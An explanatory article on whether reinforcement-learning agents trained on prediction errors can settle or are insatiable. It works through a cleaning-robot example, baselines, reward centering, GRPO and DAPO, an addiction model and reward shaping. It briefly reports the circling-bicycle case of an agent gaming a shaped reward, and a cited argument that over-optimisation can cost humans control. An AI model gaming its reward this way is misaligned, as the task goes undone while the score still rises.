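# Satiation and stopping in reinforcement-learning agents trained on prediction error

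## What is a prediction error, and what would it mean for an agent to settle?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the program receives after each action. Many reinforcement-learning methods learn from prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse things went than the program predicted. Even an excellent outcome gives an error of zero if the program fully predicted it. Some researchers have concluded that a learner of this kind can never have enough. Whether that follows depends on how the learner uses the error and on what behavior would count as "having enough".

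### A cleaning robot

This section's example is a cleaning robot in a small flat with a charging dock, a hallway and one dusty room. Researchers often use similar robots as examples. The book chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* explains reward with a robot that is rewarded whenever it disposes of dust. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses a battery-powered robot that gets a reward of 1 for every empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

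The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as where it is, whether the room is dusty, and how full the battery is. At each step it takes an *action*, such as driving on or switching on the brush, and receives a *reward*. In this example, the reward is 10 for vacuuming the dusty room and 0 for everything else. Training adjusts the *policy*, which is the rule that picks an action in each state.

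Training pushes the robot towards the largest *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, so it learns to cross the hallway even though the hallway gives no immediate reward. Most methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points in the room are worth 9 from the hallway, one step earlier, and 8.1 from the dock, two steps earlier. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It makes agents reach their goals sooner, and it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. With the same γ, a robot that received 1 point at every step for ever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

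The *value* of a state, written V, is the agent's stored estimate of the average return from that state. A state's value can differ from its reward, as in the hallway, which has a reward of 0 but a value of 9 once the robot has learned its way around.

Some tasks continue indefinitely, while others are divided into episodes. Each episode ends in a terminal state, which has a value of zero because no reward follows it. For now, we assume that the robot's episode ends when it has vacuumed the room. The robot then returns to its dock, dust settles again overnight, and a new episode starts the next morning.

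### The error, worked through

Each time the robot moves from a state s to a next state s′ and collects a reward r, it can check its old estimate against a slightly better informed one. The difference is the prediction error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms, the reward that has just arrived and the discounted value of the state the robot has reached, add up to the new estimate. The last term is the old estimate, which the robot made before it moved. Learning then shifts the old estimate part of the way towards the new one by adding α × δ to V(s), where α (alpha) is the learning rate.

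In this example, α = 0.5 and every value starts at zero. Vacuuming ends the episode, so V(s′) is zero and the error in the room is 10 minus the room's value before the update.

| Visit | Reward | Value of the room before | Prediction error | Value of the room after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The reward is 10 every time, while the error halves at each visit. By the tenth it is about 0.02.

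Errors also occur at steps that give no reward. On the second morning, the step from the hallway into the room gives no reward, but it takes the robot from a state valued at 0 to one valued at 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the hallway's value starts to climb. In this way the prediction spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. Errors at unrewarded steps can also be negative. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* describes a robot that finds the door of a dusty room locked. In the small flat, the hallway has a value of 9 after many mornings. If the robot now meets a locked door, and nothing else in the flat gives reward, the error is 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. No reward was due at that step, so the error comes entirely from the drop in predicted future reward.

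Neuroscientists found the same pattern in animals. Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997 that most of the midbrain dopamine neurons they recorded in monkeys fired more at unexpected rewards, did not change their firing at fully expected ones, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank this result among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect the field to heavily revise or drop the theory that dopamine signals prediction errors. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, have since reported that mice learned what a tone meant in a tenth as many trials when the trials came ten times further apart, which standard versions of the theory do not predict.

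### Habituation and satiation

The table shows *habituation*, in which a response fades with repetition because the baseline, the level the reward is compared with, rises to match the reward. Here the response is the error and the baseline is the room's value. Ten points on the third morning still add as much to the return as ten points on the first, and the robot has no appetite for dust that the first two mornings could have satisfied. If the room became dirtier for a few weeks and the reward rose to 20, the baseline would rise towards 20. The first ordinary morning afterwards would then produce an error of about −10, even though the same 10 points had once produced an error of +10.

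*Satiation* is the loss of a reward's worth because the agent has filled the need that the reward serves. To isolate it, suppose the robot now earns its points at the dock, where each minute of charging gives one point for every ten per cent of the battery that is empty when the minute begins. A minute gives 8 points at 20 per cent charge, 1 point at 90 per cent, and none at full charge. Suppose too that the robot has charged hundreds of times and that its state includes the battery level, so that its values predict these rewards exactly. The prediction error is then zero throughout, and no baseline is adjusting, yet the reward falls from 8 to 0 because the battery is filling.

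Satiation and habituation also reverse differently. When driving drains the battery, the 8 points return immediately, because the robot has nothing to unlearn. Habituation wears off only as the baseline falls, which in this robot requires experience of smaller rewards.

Modellers commonly place needs such as the battery level in the state, even though a need seems to belong to the agent and not to its surroundings. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that a modeller dealing with hunger can always redraw the boundary between agent and environment so that the need counts as part of the environment, and the reward depends on it as on anything else there.

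People conflate the two effects in everyday talk, and some researchers do too. Gershman lists two findings under hedonic adaptation: lottery winners are in general no happier than other people, and people enjoy a food less as they keep eating it. The first looks like habituation. In the second, the eaters are at least partly sated, and many of them will want the food again the next day.

### Four ways to settle

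An observer can check whether a cleaning robot settles, but it is unclear what would count as the robot feeling "never satisfied". There are four separate things to look for when checking whether it settles.

An agent *converges* when learning stops changing its policy. Sutton and Barto report that, for a fixed policy, the update rule above brings the values to the correct ones if the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. With a constant learning rate and an unpredictable world, the values keep fluctuating with the latest outcomes, but the policy can stay the same. If vacuuming beats leaving by a wide margin, the robot will keep vacuuming while the room's value varies between 9 and 11. An agent can also stay fully active after it converges. A robot in a building with many rooms, where dust keeps falling, may have found the best possible route months ago and still drive it at full power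 every day.

*Staying* means keeping to one state or one option. If the robot finds one very dusty room and never leaves it, it has stayed. It has not converged, because learning is still changing how it steers around the furniture, and it is not resting, because its brush is running at full speed.

*Resting* means that effort falls. A robot is resting if it lowers its brush speed once the floors are fairly clean, then moves slowly from room to room looking for new dust. It has not stayed in one place or finished, and it may still be learning what time of day dust appears.

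*Ending* means terminating the task. Mathematically, the agent enters a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. A timer that sends the robot home after its first hour ends the episode long before the policy has converged. An agent can also hurry towards the end without ever resting on the way. Sutton and Barto mention robots that learn to escape from a maze and lose 1 point for every step they spend inside. Leaving sooner loses fewer points, so a trained robot takes the quickest route it knows to the exit.

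A claim that some kind of agent never settles is therefore incomplete without the sense of "settle" that is meant. When most people call such machines insatiable, they picture something like the tireless robot in the large building. That robot converged long ago, even though it never rests and never ends.

### Three things called "training on prediction error"

The phrase "trained on prediction error" is also ambiguous, because it covers three designs that give the robot different things to pursue.

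In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prediction error is a *teaching signal*. Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal, which defines what the agent is to maximise, from the reinforcement signal, which drives changes in its values and policy. The error is the reinforcement signal. They illustrate the distinction with a common design called actor–critic. The critic learns the values using a rule that pushes the error towards zero, while the actor learns the policy using a rule that favours actions followed by positive errors.

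Under that last rule, the robot keeps working for the reward even after the positive errors stop. After many mornings, the room has a value of 10. Vacuuming now gives an error of 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot has nothing more to learn from it. If the robot could instead skip the work and end the episode with no reward, the error would be 0 − 10 = −10. Vacuuming is still better by 10 points, so the policy keeps it.

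The second design makes the *signed error the reward*. Gershman replaces r with δ in the formula for the return, so the agent seeks the largest discounted sum of future errors. He calls this quantity expected prediction error. He wants to explain how an agent could choose its own goals, and he wants a goal to stop motivating the agent once the agent has mastered it. Under this design, the robot receives the shrinking numbers in the table as its reward. Related designs reward other kinds of improvement, such as a rise in the agent's skill.

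The third design rewards the agent for surprise, measured as the size of the prediction error regardless of its sign. Gershman describes one such system, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues built in 2020. It learned two sets of values at once, one from the task's reward and one from the size of the prediction error. The agent used the surprise-based values to choose actions during training, so that it would explore, and switched to the task-based values at test time. In other systems, the error is in predicting the next sensor readings rather than reward.

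Three events in the flat are enough to distinguish the designs. The figures show what each robot would count as reward while the values still predict the original 10 points.

| Event | Error only teaches | Signed error is the reward | Surprise is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming, first morning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vacuuming, third morning | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Locked door after many mornings | 0 | −9 | 9 |

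On the first morning, the robots' rewards are indistinguishable. By the third, two of them get only a quarter of the reward that the ordinary learner gets for the clean room. The locked door then gives the robot that seeks good news a large negative reward, while the one that seeks any news gets nearly as much reward as it did on the first morning.

*Frustration due to reward prediction error* argues that the ordinary learner, an agent that maximises reward, is insatiable because its expectations keep catching up with whatever it gets. By the definitions above, the argument starts from habituation, in a design that uses the error only for learning, and concludes that the agent never rests or ends. Each of those steps could fail separately, and an argument that fails for the ordinary learner might still hold for an agent rewarded for better-than-expected outcomes or for surprise. So which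 of these designs, if any, produces an agent that never settles, and in which of the four senses?

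## Does learning from prediction errors make an agent insatiable?

Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, argues that it does. His case in *Frustration due to reward prediction error* has four steps:

1. An agent that learns from prediction errors keeps updating its predictions, so the reward it expects follows the reward it has recently had.
2. A cleaning robot that spends a while in an unusually dusty building therefore comes to expect that much dust. The abundance stops producing positive errors, which Hyvärinen links to pleasure.
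3. Back in ordinary rooms, the robot gets less than it now predicts. The errors turn negative, and he equates negative errors with frustration, a form of suffering.
4. Frustration forces the robot to try harder, and because its designers built it to maximise reward, "nothing can possibly be enough".

He adds that a merciful programmer could include a stopping criterion that lets the agent stop once it has collected a fixed amount of reward. He thinks humans did not evolve one. This weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because a robot with a stopping criterion could learn its values from exactly the same prediction errors as a robot without one. The learning rule alone therefore cannot be what makes an agent insatiable.

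Hyvärinen makes two claims, and either could hold without the other. The first, about the learning signal, is that good outcomes stop registering as better than expected. The second, about the objective, is that more reward is always better for an agent that maximises reward. A robot with frozen predictions would keep getting positive errors forever and would still prefer more dust to less. A robot with a stopping criterion would get used to its reward, but would also have a point at which it was done.

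### What a robot does when the error is zero

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it spends at its dock, in a task that never ends, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The return from staying at the dock is 10, and once the robot has learned this, each further step produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

The robot stays at the dock for the same reason that the trained cleaning robot keeps vacuuming. If it left for one step without reward, then came back and stayed, its return would be 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 10 for staying throughout. When its prediction error is zero, the robot stops learning about the dock, but staying is still worth 1 point more.

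Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of someone who puts the right money into a soda machine and gets the soda they expected. The prediction error is zero, so they learn nothing about the machine, but they still enjoy the soda. He also describes experiments in which Berridge and Robinson changed dopamine signals in rats. This affected how strongly the rats learned to seek a reward but not their facial expressions of pleasure, which did change when opioid signals were altered. If that is right, a shrinking dopamine error is poor evidence that pleasure is fading, even in an animal that feels pleasure.

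The robot's supposed frustration at a smaller reward will make it work harder only if harder work is one of its available actions and gains more reward than the effort takes away. Suppose the dock starts giving 0.5 points per step instead of 1. The first error is 0.5 + 9 − 10 = −0.5, and the dock's estimated value begins to fall towards 5, where the errors return to zero. If the robot estimates that another dock is worth 7, including the trip, it will move once its estimate for the old dock drops below 7. If its best alternative is worth 3, it will stay and receive half its former reward.

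### Why a moving baseline leaves the goal alone

The dock robot compares stored values, whereas policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly. After each action, they shift the policy in the direction that makes that action more likely (∇log π(a|s)), by an amount proportional to the return that followed. Programmers usually subtract a baseline b(s) from the return first, often the value of the state. A return of 10 then has no effect on the policy in a state where 10 is normal, which looks like the habituation that Hyvärinen describes.

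Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the baseline contributes

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The second uses the fact that the action probabilities add up to 1 under any policy, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline may differ between states and rise with experience, as long as it doesn't depend on the action the agent picks.

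In the dock example, subtracting a baseline makes the updates far less noisy without changing their average. If the robot currently stays or takes the detour with equal probability, and a single adjustable number, its preference for staying, sets those odds, each update adds half the return to the preference after staying and subtracts half the return after the detour. With returns of 10 for staying and 9 for the detour, staying raises the preference by 5 and the detour lowers it by 4.5, for an average change of +0.25. If the programmer subtracts a baseline of 9.5, the returns become +0.5 and −0.5. Staying now raises the preference by 0.25. The detour does too, because subtracting half of −0.5 adds 0.25, so the average change is still +0.25.

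*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) puts the moving baseline into the reward. Its agents keep a running estimate of their average reward and subtract it from every reward before learning. The robot at the dock has an average reward of 1, so every step there counts as 0 and the dock's value is also 0. An unrewarded step elsewhere now counts as −1, so staying is still better than leaving.

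The reason for centering is numerical. In a task that never ends, every state's value contains the same large constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ. This constant doesn't affect the choice between actions, but an ordinary learner still has to estimate it for each state. Naik and colleagues give the example of a loop of three states, where moving from A to B earns a reward of 3 and the other two moves earn nothing. With γ = 0.9 the values are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96, and with γ = 0.99 they are about 101, 99 and 100. The centered values are about 1, −1 and 0 in both cases.

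Naik and colleagues' main test was a queueing problem, in which an agent uses the number of free servers to decide whether to accept or reject jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. At γ = 0.999, the ordinary agent's learned values had a typical size of 1,434, compared with 0.51 for the centered agent's. Only the ordinary agent performed worse as γ approached 1. They also tried adding the same constant, between −8 and 8, to every reward, which in an endless task leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ordinary agent's learning varied greatly with the constant, while the centered agent learned about equally well with all of them. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centering raised the rate of reward in simulated robot-control tasks by an average of about 9 to 158 per cent, depending on the algorithm.

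These agents subtract their average reward from each reward they receive, and they generally collect more reward as a result. Centering rewards in this way is safe only because the task never ends. Naik and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0, and wandering for ever becomes as good as going straight to the goal. Subtracting a constant from each step's reward changes the total by an amount that depends on the number of steps, which the agent controls in this task. A baseline on the reward can therefore remove an agent's reason to finish the task, which the baseline in the policy gradient cannot do.

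### Language models and the prompts they have solved

Developers of language models use a baseline they recalculate for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, introduced this method as group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker scores each one. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This gives the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

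With eight answers, and a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the numbers are:

| Correct answers | Average score | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all eight answers are correct, every score equals the average. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, so the advantages are zero and the model no longer learns from its reward on that prompt.

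Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so a reward of 100 for a correct answer gives the same advantages as a reward of 1. It also gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct. Without the division, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.125 and the wrong one has −0.875. The absolute values of all eight add up to 1.75, or 44 per cent of the total for a half-solved prompt. With the division, they add up to 5.3, or 66 per cent of the half-solved total. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised this as a bias towards questions that are too easy or too hard, and proposed leaving the division out.

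A model that always solves a prompt keeps solving it, since nothing in the reward pushes it to change. If training on other prompts later damages the skill and one answer in eight is wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the strongest correction possible in a group of this size. An advantage of zero doesn't show that the model is satisfied, because all eight answers also get zero when they all fail.

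When a model's answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, the prediction errors are zero, and engineers regard the computing time as wasted. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. Its method discards the all-correct and all-wrong prompts and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. When this step was added to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 per cent. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le et al., 2025) keeps the prompts that *DAPO* discards and trains the model to make the answers more likely if all are correct and less likely if all are wrong. Words the model was less certain about are pushed up more when the answers are correct and pushed down less when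 they are wrong.

Hyvärinen's description of a learner that always needs more fits the people running the training rather than the model. They want the model to improve, so they replace the prompts it has mastered with harder ones.

### An error that never fades

Hyvärinen blames insatiability on the fading of prediction errors, but that fading also allows learning to finish. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish worked out what would happen if an error could not fade. He started from the theory that brief bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so under this theory the brain would receive a positive error with every dose, however well it had learned to predict the dose.

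In the notation used so far, and leaving aside his treatment of delays, his rule for the error is

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds. The formula takes the larger of two numbers, so the error can never fall below D.

A drugged version of the cleaning robot might get 10 points for the dusty room, with D = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. Over the first four visits, the room's value rises to 5.5, 8.25, 9.63 and 10.31. An ordinary robot's value would level off at 10. Once the drugged robot's value passes 10, the first number inside the brackets is below 1, so the floor of 1 applies and every later visit adds 0.5. By the hundredth visit, the robot values the room at 58, though the room still gives 10 points.

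The result requires the floor. If the drug only added 1 to each error, the value would settle at 11, where the error would be 10 − 11 + 1 = 0. The drug would then act like a slightly larger reward, and the robot would get used to it in the normal way.

In Redish's simulations, agents chose between a drug and an ordinary reward. The longer their experience with the drug, the more often they chose it, and eventually they passed up larger ordinary rewards to get it. But a big enough ordinary reward still drew them away, and a higher cost still reduced their drug-taking, though about half as steeply as it reduced their pursuit of ordinary rewards. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without bound. When he made each dose weaken the effect of later rewards and drugs by 1 per cent, values stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before.

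The model predicts that *blocking*, which occurs with food, should not occur with a drug. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the food, the rat learns little about the tone. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. A drug would always produce an error, so the rat should learn about the tone as well.

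Redish recounts that the early results contradicted his model. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler reported in 2007 that blocking occurred with a drug too. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever will keep gaining value, because each dose still produces a positive prediction error. Instead, the rats behaved more like animals that had noticed the smaller doses.

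Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, looked for differences between individual rats. All the rats showed blocking with food, and most also showed it with nicotine. The exceptions were the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine, which behaved as the model predicts. Redish takes this as a sign that the theory describes the minority of animals that become addicted, and he points out that most animals in drug experiments take less of a drug when it becomes harder to get. That is plausible, but he narrowed the theory only after it had failed for animals in general, so the narrower version needs new tests on animals that experimenters identify beforehand.

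Other modellers changed the theory instead. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), Dezfouli and colleagues combined Redish's drug term with a learner that measures rewards against their average, and let long-term drug use raise the threshold a reward has to exceed. Because of this rising threshold, their model predicts blocking with cocaine, whereas a permanently positive error had led to the wrong prediction.

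Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, measured how rats' dopamine neurons responded to two tones, one that signaled sugar water and one that signaled an infusion of remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. If prediction errors caused by the drug accumulate, the neurons should come to respond far more to the drug tone. In 21 neurons, the responses to the two tones did not differ significantly, even though the rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar water. With so few neurons, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but runaway growth should have produced a large one.

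Lehmann and colleagues did find that experience with opioids made the neurons fire more strongly to the drug tone, the sugar tone, a tone followed by nothing, and the sugar water itself. A second experiment, which compared water alone with water plus the drug, gave broadly similar results. They suggest that opioids increase the response to rewards and cues in general. They add that many rats choose a modest food reward over a drug when they can have only one, which is hard to explain if the drug has become more valuable to them than everything else.

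The runaway error is therefore doubtful as an account of addiction, except perhaps in some animals. The mathematics still works, and it shows that learning from errors can produce a value that never stops growing only if the error includes a part that no prediction can cancel, which the ordinary learner's error lacks.

### Does a maximiser ever have enough?

Hyvärinen's other claim still holds, because it does not depend on prediction errors. A maximiser will choose a return of 11 over 10, and a million and one over a million. No total is so large that the agent becomes indifferent to an extra point, and this would also be true of an agent that had never updated a prediction.

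An agent that always prefers more reward can still come to rest. The robot at the dock is a maximiser, but if no step in its world gives more than 1 point, no policy can earn a return above 10, which the robot already gets. It would leave for a higher return, but none is available, so it stays permanently. A maximiser will also rest when effort loses more reward than it gains. If each minute of brushing uses battery worth 2 points and collects dust worth 1 point, a robot will switch its brush off until the room gets dusty enough.

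Hyvärinen imagines a robot called Pat, whose programmer wants a large building spotless and has Pat clean it every minute not needed for charging, maintenance or safety. Pat is restless because there is always another room to clean and its program has no penalty for continuing. A programmer who wanted Pat to stop could penalize it for wasting battery, or could set a target that counts as enough, though such targets raise problems discussed in a later section.

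Training also doesn't produce an agent that perfectly maximises its objective. Hyvärinen writes that insatiability follows "by definition" from programming an agent to maximise reward, but the definition covers only the objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that a trained system satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and give three reasons why it fails in practice. A cleaning robot's network, for example, may be too small to represent the best policy, its training flats may differ from the flats where people use it, and its programmers may have stopped the training before it found the best policy that the network could represent. Each of these gaps makes the robot worse at maximising reward, so it would be a perfect maximiser only if all three were exactly zero.

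A robot trained to maximise dust collection might stop early, for instance because every training flat was small and it learned to go home after the third room. It might equally drive around all night in a flat that is already clean. Falling short of the maximum is no reason to expect the robot to stop rather than carry on. Maier and colleagues conclude from this shortfall that pushing very general systems ever harder towards an imperfect objective is liable to end in humans losing control of them, and that developers should therefore limit the optimisation in advance.

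## What does an agent do when improvement itself is the reward?

In Gershman's design, the reward is the signed prediction error, so a room that gives 10 points every morning is worth less to the agent each time. Whether the agent must therefore keep improving forever depends on what the improvement is measured against, and the simplest case is a fixed scale.

### A fixed yardstick

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is the change in how clean the flat is, on a fixed scale from 0 to 10. If φ (phi) is the level on this scale, each step gives a reward of φ(next) − φ(now). A robot that takes the flat from 0 to 4, then to 7, then to 10 receives 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 10. The levels in between cancel because each is added when the robot reaches it and subtracted when the robot moves on. Without discounting, this telescoping sum always equals the last level minus the first.

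The robot therefore earns nothing by undoing and repeating its work. If it tips its dust back onto the floor and vacuums it up again, it loses 10 points and regains them. It also has no reason to hurry, because it earns the same score whether it finishes cleaning the flat by breakfast or in the last minute of the day.

Discounting gives it a reason. The robot reaches the level φ(sₜ₊₁) at step t, which adds it with weight γᵗ, and leaves it one step later, which subtracts it with the smaller weight γᵗ⁺¹. A fraction 1 − γ of each later level survives:

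Σ γᵗ [φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)] = −φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ₊₁)

The starting level is the same whatever the robot does, so the best policy is the one with the largest discounted sum of later levels. An ordinary robot that received the level itself as its reward at every step would choose the same policy. With γ = 0.9 and a flat that starts at 0, the totals are:

| What the robot does | Discounted return |
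|---|---|
| Cleans the flat in one step and keeps it clean | 10 |
| Waits one step, then does the same | 9 |
| Cleans the flat and dirties it again, for ever | 5.26 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Once the flat is at 10, the robot gets no more reward, but it keeps the flat clean because any change would be a loss. An agent rewarded only for improvement on a fixed scale therefore climbs as high as it can and stays there.

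### A small change that makes every policy tie

If the programmer also discounts the next level, so that the reward is γφ(next) − φ(now), everything cancels over an endless horizon except −φ(start), and all policies tie. Cleaning the flat in one step now earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, but each later step in the clean flat earns 9 − 10 = −1. Discounted back to the start, those endless losses add up to −9, so the robot ends up with 0, the same as if it had done nothing.

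This is useless as an agent's only reward, but programmers can safely add it to another reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever φ is. The technique, called *potential-based reward shaping*, lets a programmer give the agent hints without changing the task. They also proved that the only other kind of change that preserves the best policy in every task is multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

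The usual warning about rewarding improvement is the bicycle that rode in circles. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of training an agent to ride to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, and it ended up circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point per step, earns 100 at the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that does not discount future rewards does better by going round for ever than by collecting the prize. If each step back loses a further 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points in total, the same as without the bonus.

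In tasks that end, φ has to be zero in the terminal state. Otherwise the last term does not cancel, and it can change which ending is best or when the agent should reach it.

A good choice of φ is an estimate of the state's value, since the agent then has less left to learn. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own current estimate, which changes as it learns. The reward is r + k[γV(s′) − V(s)], where k scales the added term. At k = 1 this reward equals the prediction error, so the agent is learning to predict and maximise its own errors.

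In the dusty room, vacuuming gives 10 points and ends the episode, so such a robot's reward is 10 − V, where V is its prediction of that same reward. The two are equal only at V = 5, so the robot settles there and keeps receiving 5 points every morning. It gets used to only half of the reward because its baseline predicts the errors, not the original points. Adamczyk and colleagues show that when the prediction is subtracted with a different strength k, the original values shrink by a factor of 1 + k and the best policy stays the same.

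Their proof of convergence covers only values of k below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at the discount factor of 0.99 they used for Atari video games. On those games they tried values of k from 0.5 to 10, and values around 2 worked best. With the best k for each game, scores rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 of 40 games and fell in 6. Choosing k after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is, but an agent that could not settle on anything would probably not have played this well.

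### A baseline that follows the reward

We can model habituation directly by giving the agent a baseline b that moves towards each reward r it receives. The agent's reward is then r − b, and after each step b changes by η(r − b), where η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1. A large η makes the agent get used to rewards quickly. Naik and colleagues use the same update for their running average.

The effect on the return takes only a few lines to work out. Let R be the ordinary discounted return, Σ γᵗrₜ, and let B be the discounted sum of the baselines, Σ γᵗbₜ. The update says that

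bₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)bₜ + ηrₜ

Multiplying both sides by γᵗ⁺¹ and adding up over all steps gives

B − b₀ = γ(1 − η)B + γηR

Solving for B and subtracting it from R gives the return of the habituating agent:

R − B = [(1 − γ)R − b₀] / [1 − γ(1 − η)]

The starting baseline b₀ is the same for every policy, so it adds only a constant. The rest is the ordinary return multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − η)), which is positive, so a policy that beats another on ordinary reward also beats it after habituation. This also follows from Ng and colleagues' theorem, because r − b equals a scaled-down r plus a shaping term in which φ is proportional to b.

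We can check the formula on the dock example. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 10. With η = 0.5 and a baseline that starts at 0, the robot receives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the discounted sum is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. This is 0.182 of the original return, which matches the formula's 0.1/0.55 = 0.182.

A robot that is fully used to the dock receives 0 per step there. If it leaves for one unrewarded step, it receives −1 and its baseline drops to 0.5. When it returns, the dock exceeds this baseline, so the robot receives 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. Discounted, these rewards add up to 0.82, which is less than the 1 it lost by leaving, so the robot stays at the dock.

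The detour reduces this robot's return by only 0.18, however, compared with 1 for an ordinary robot. Habituation keeps the order of the options but narrows the gaps between them, which can make an agent less inclined to move. Suppose a better dock would add 5 to the ordinary return, but getting there takes effort that subtracts 1, and the robot never gets used to that effort. An ordinary robot would go, but the habituated robot stays because the new dock adds only 0.91 to its return.

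### Short lives and rising sequences

The derivation assumed an endless, discounted future. Over a finite life without discounting, the result is different. Each reward r − b is the change in the baseline divided by η, so the sum telescopes to

(final b − first b)/η

What counts is now where the baseline ends up, and late rewards affect that more than early ones. With η = 0.5 and a baseline that starts at 0:

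| Rewards received | Rewards after subtracting the baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |

The agent prefers rewards in rising order to the same rewards in falling order. It would even give up a point to avoid the fall, since it prefers the last row, which totals 2 ordinary points, to 2, 1, 0, which totals 3. Gershman cites studies in which people made similar choices. They usually preferred payments that rose over time, in some cases even when the total was lower, and they usually preferred discomfort that eased to discomfort that grew.

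If such an agent can end the episode itself, it has a reason to stop before its reward drops. In the falling sequence, it would leave before the 0 arrives, because a step without reward now takes a point off its total. An ordinary agent would end with the same total whether it left or stayed.

This concern with the ending almost disappears when rewards are discounted over many steps. The final baseline has a weight of γᵀ/(1 − γ(1 − η)) in the return, where T is the number of steps. For γ = 0.9, η = 0.5 and T = 50, this weight is less than 0.01.

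### What does make an agent restless

The result for the endless case requires a single baseline for everything the agent does and a reward exactly proportional to the gap between r and b. An agent can become restless if either condition fails, if it plans only a few steps ahead, or if it cannot tell what its baseline is.

Imagine a robot that visits one of two feeders at each step. Feeder A always gives 10 points and feeder B always gives 6. Each feeder has its own baseline, which starts at 0, moves halfway towards the reward when the robot visits that feeder, and falls by half when it does not. The robot picks the feeder whose reward minus baseline is larger.

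| Visit | A would bring | B would bring | The robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.5 | B |
| 5 | 6.88 | 2.25 | A |

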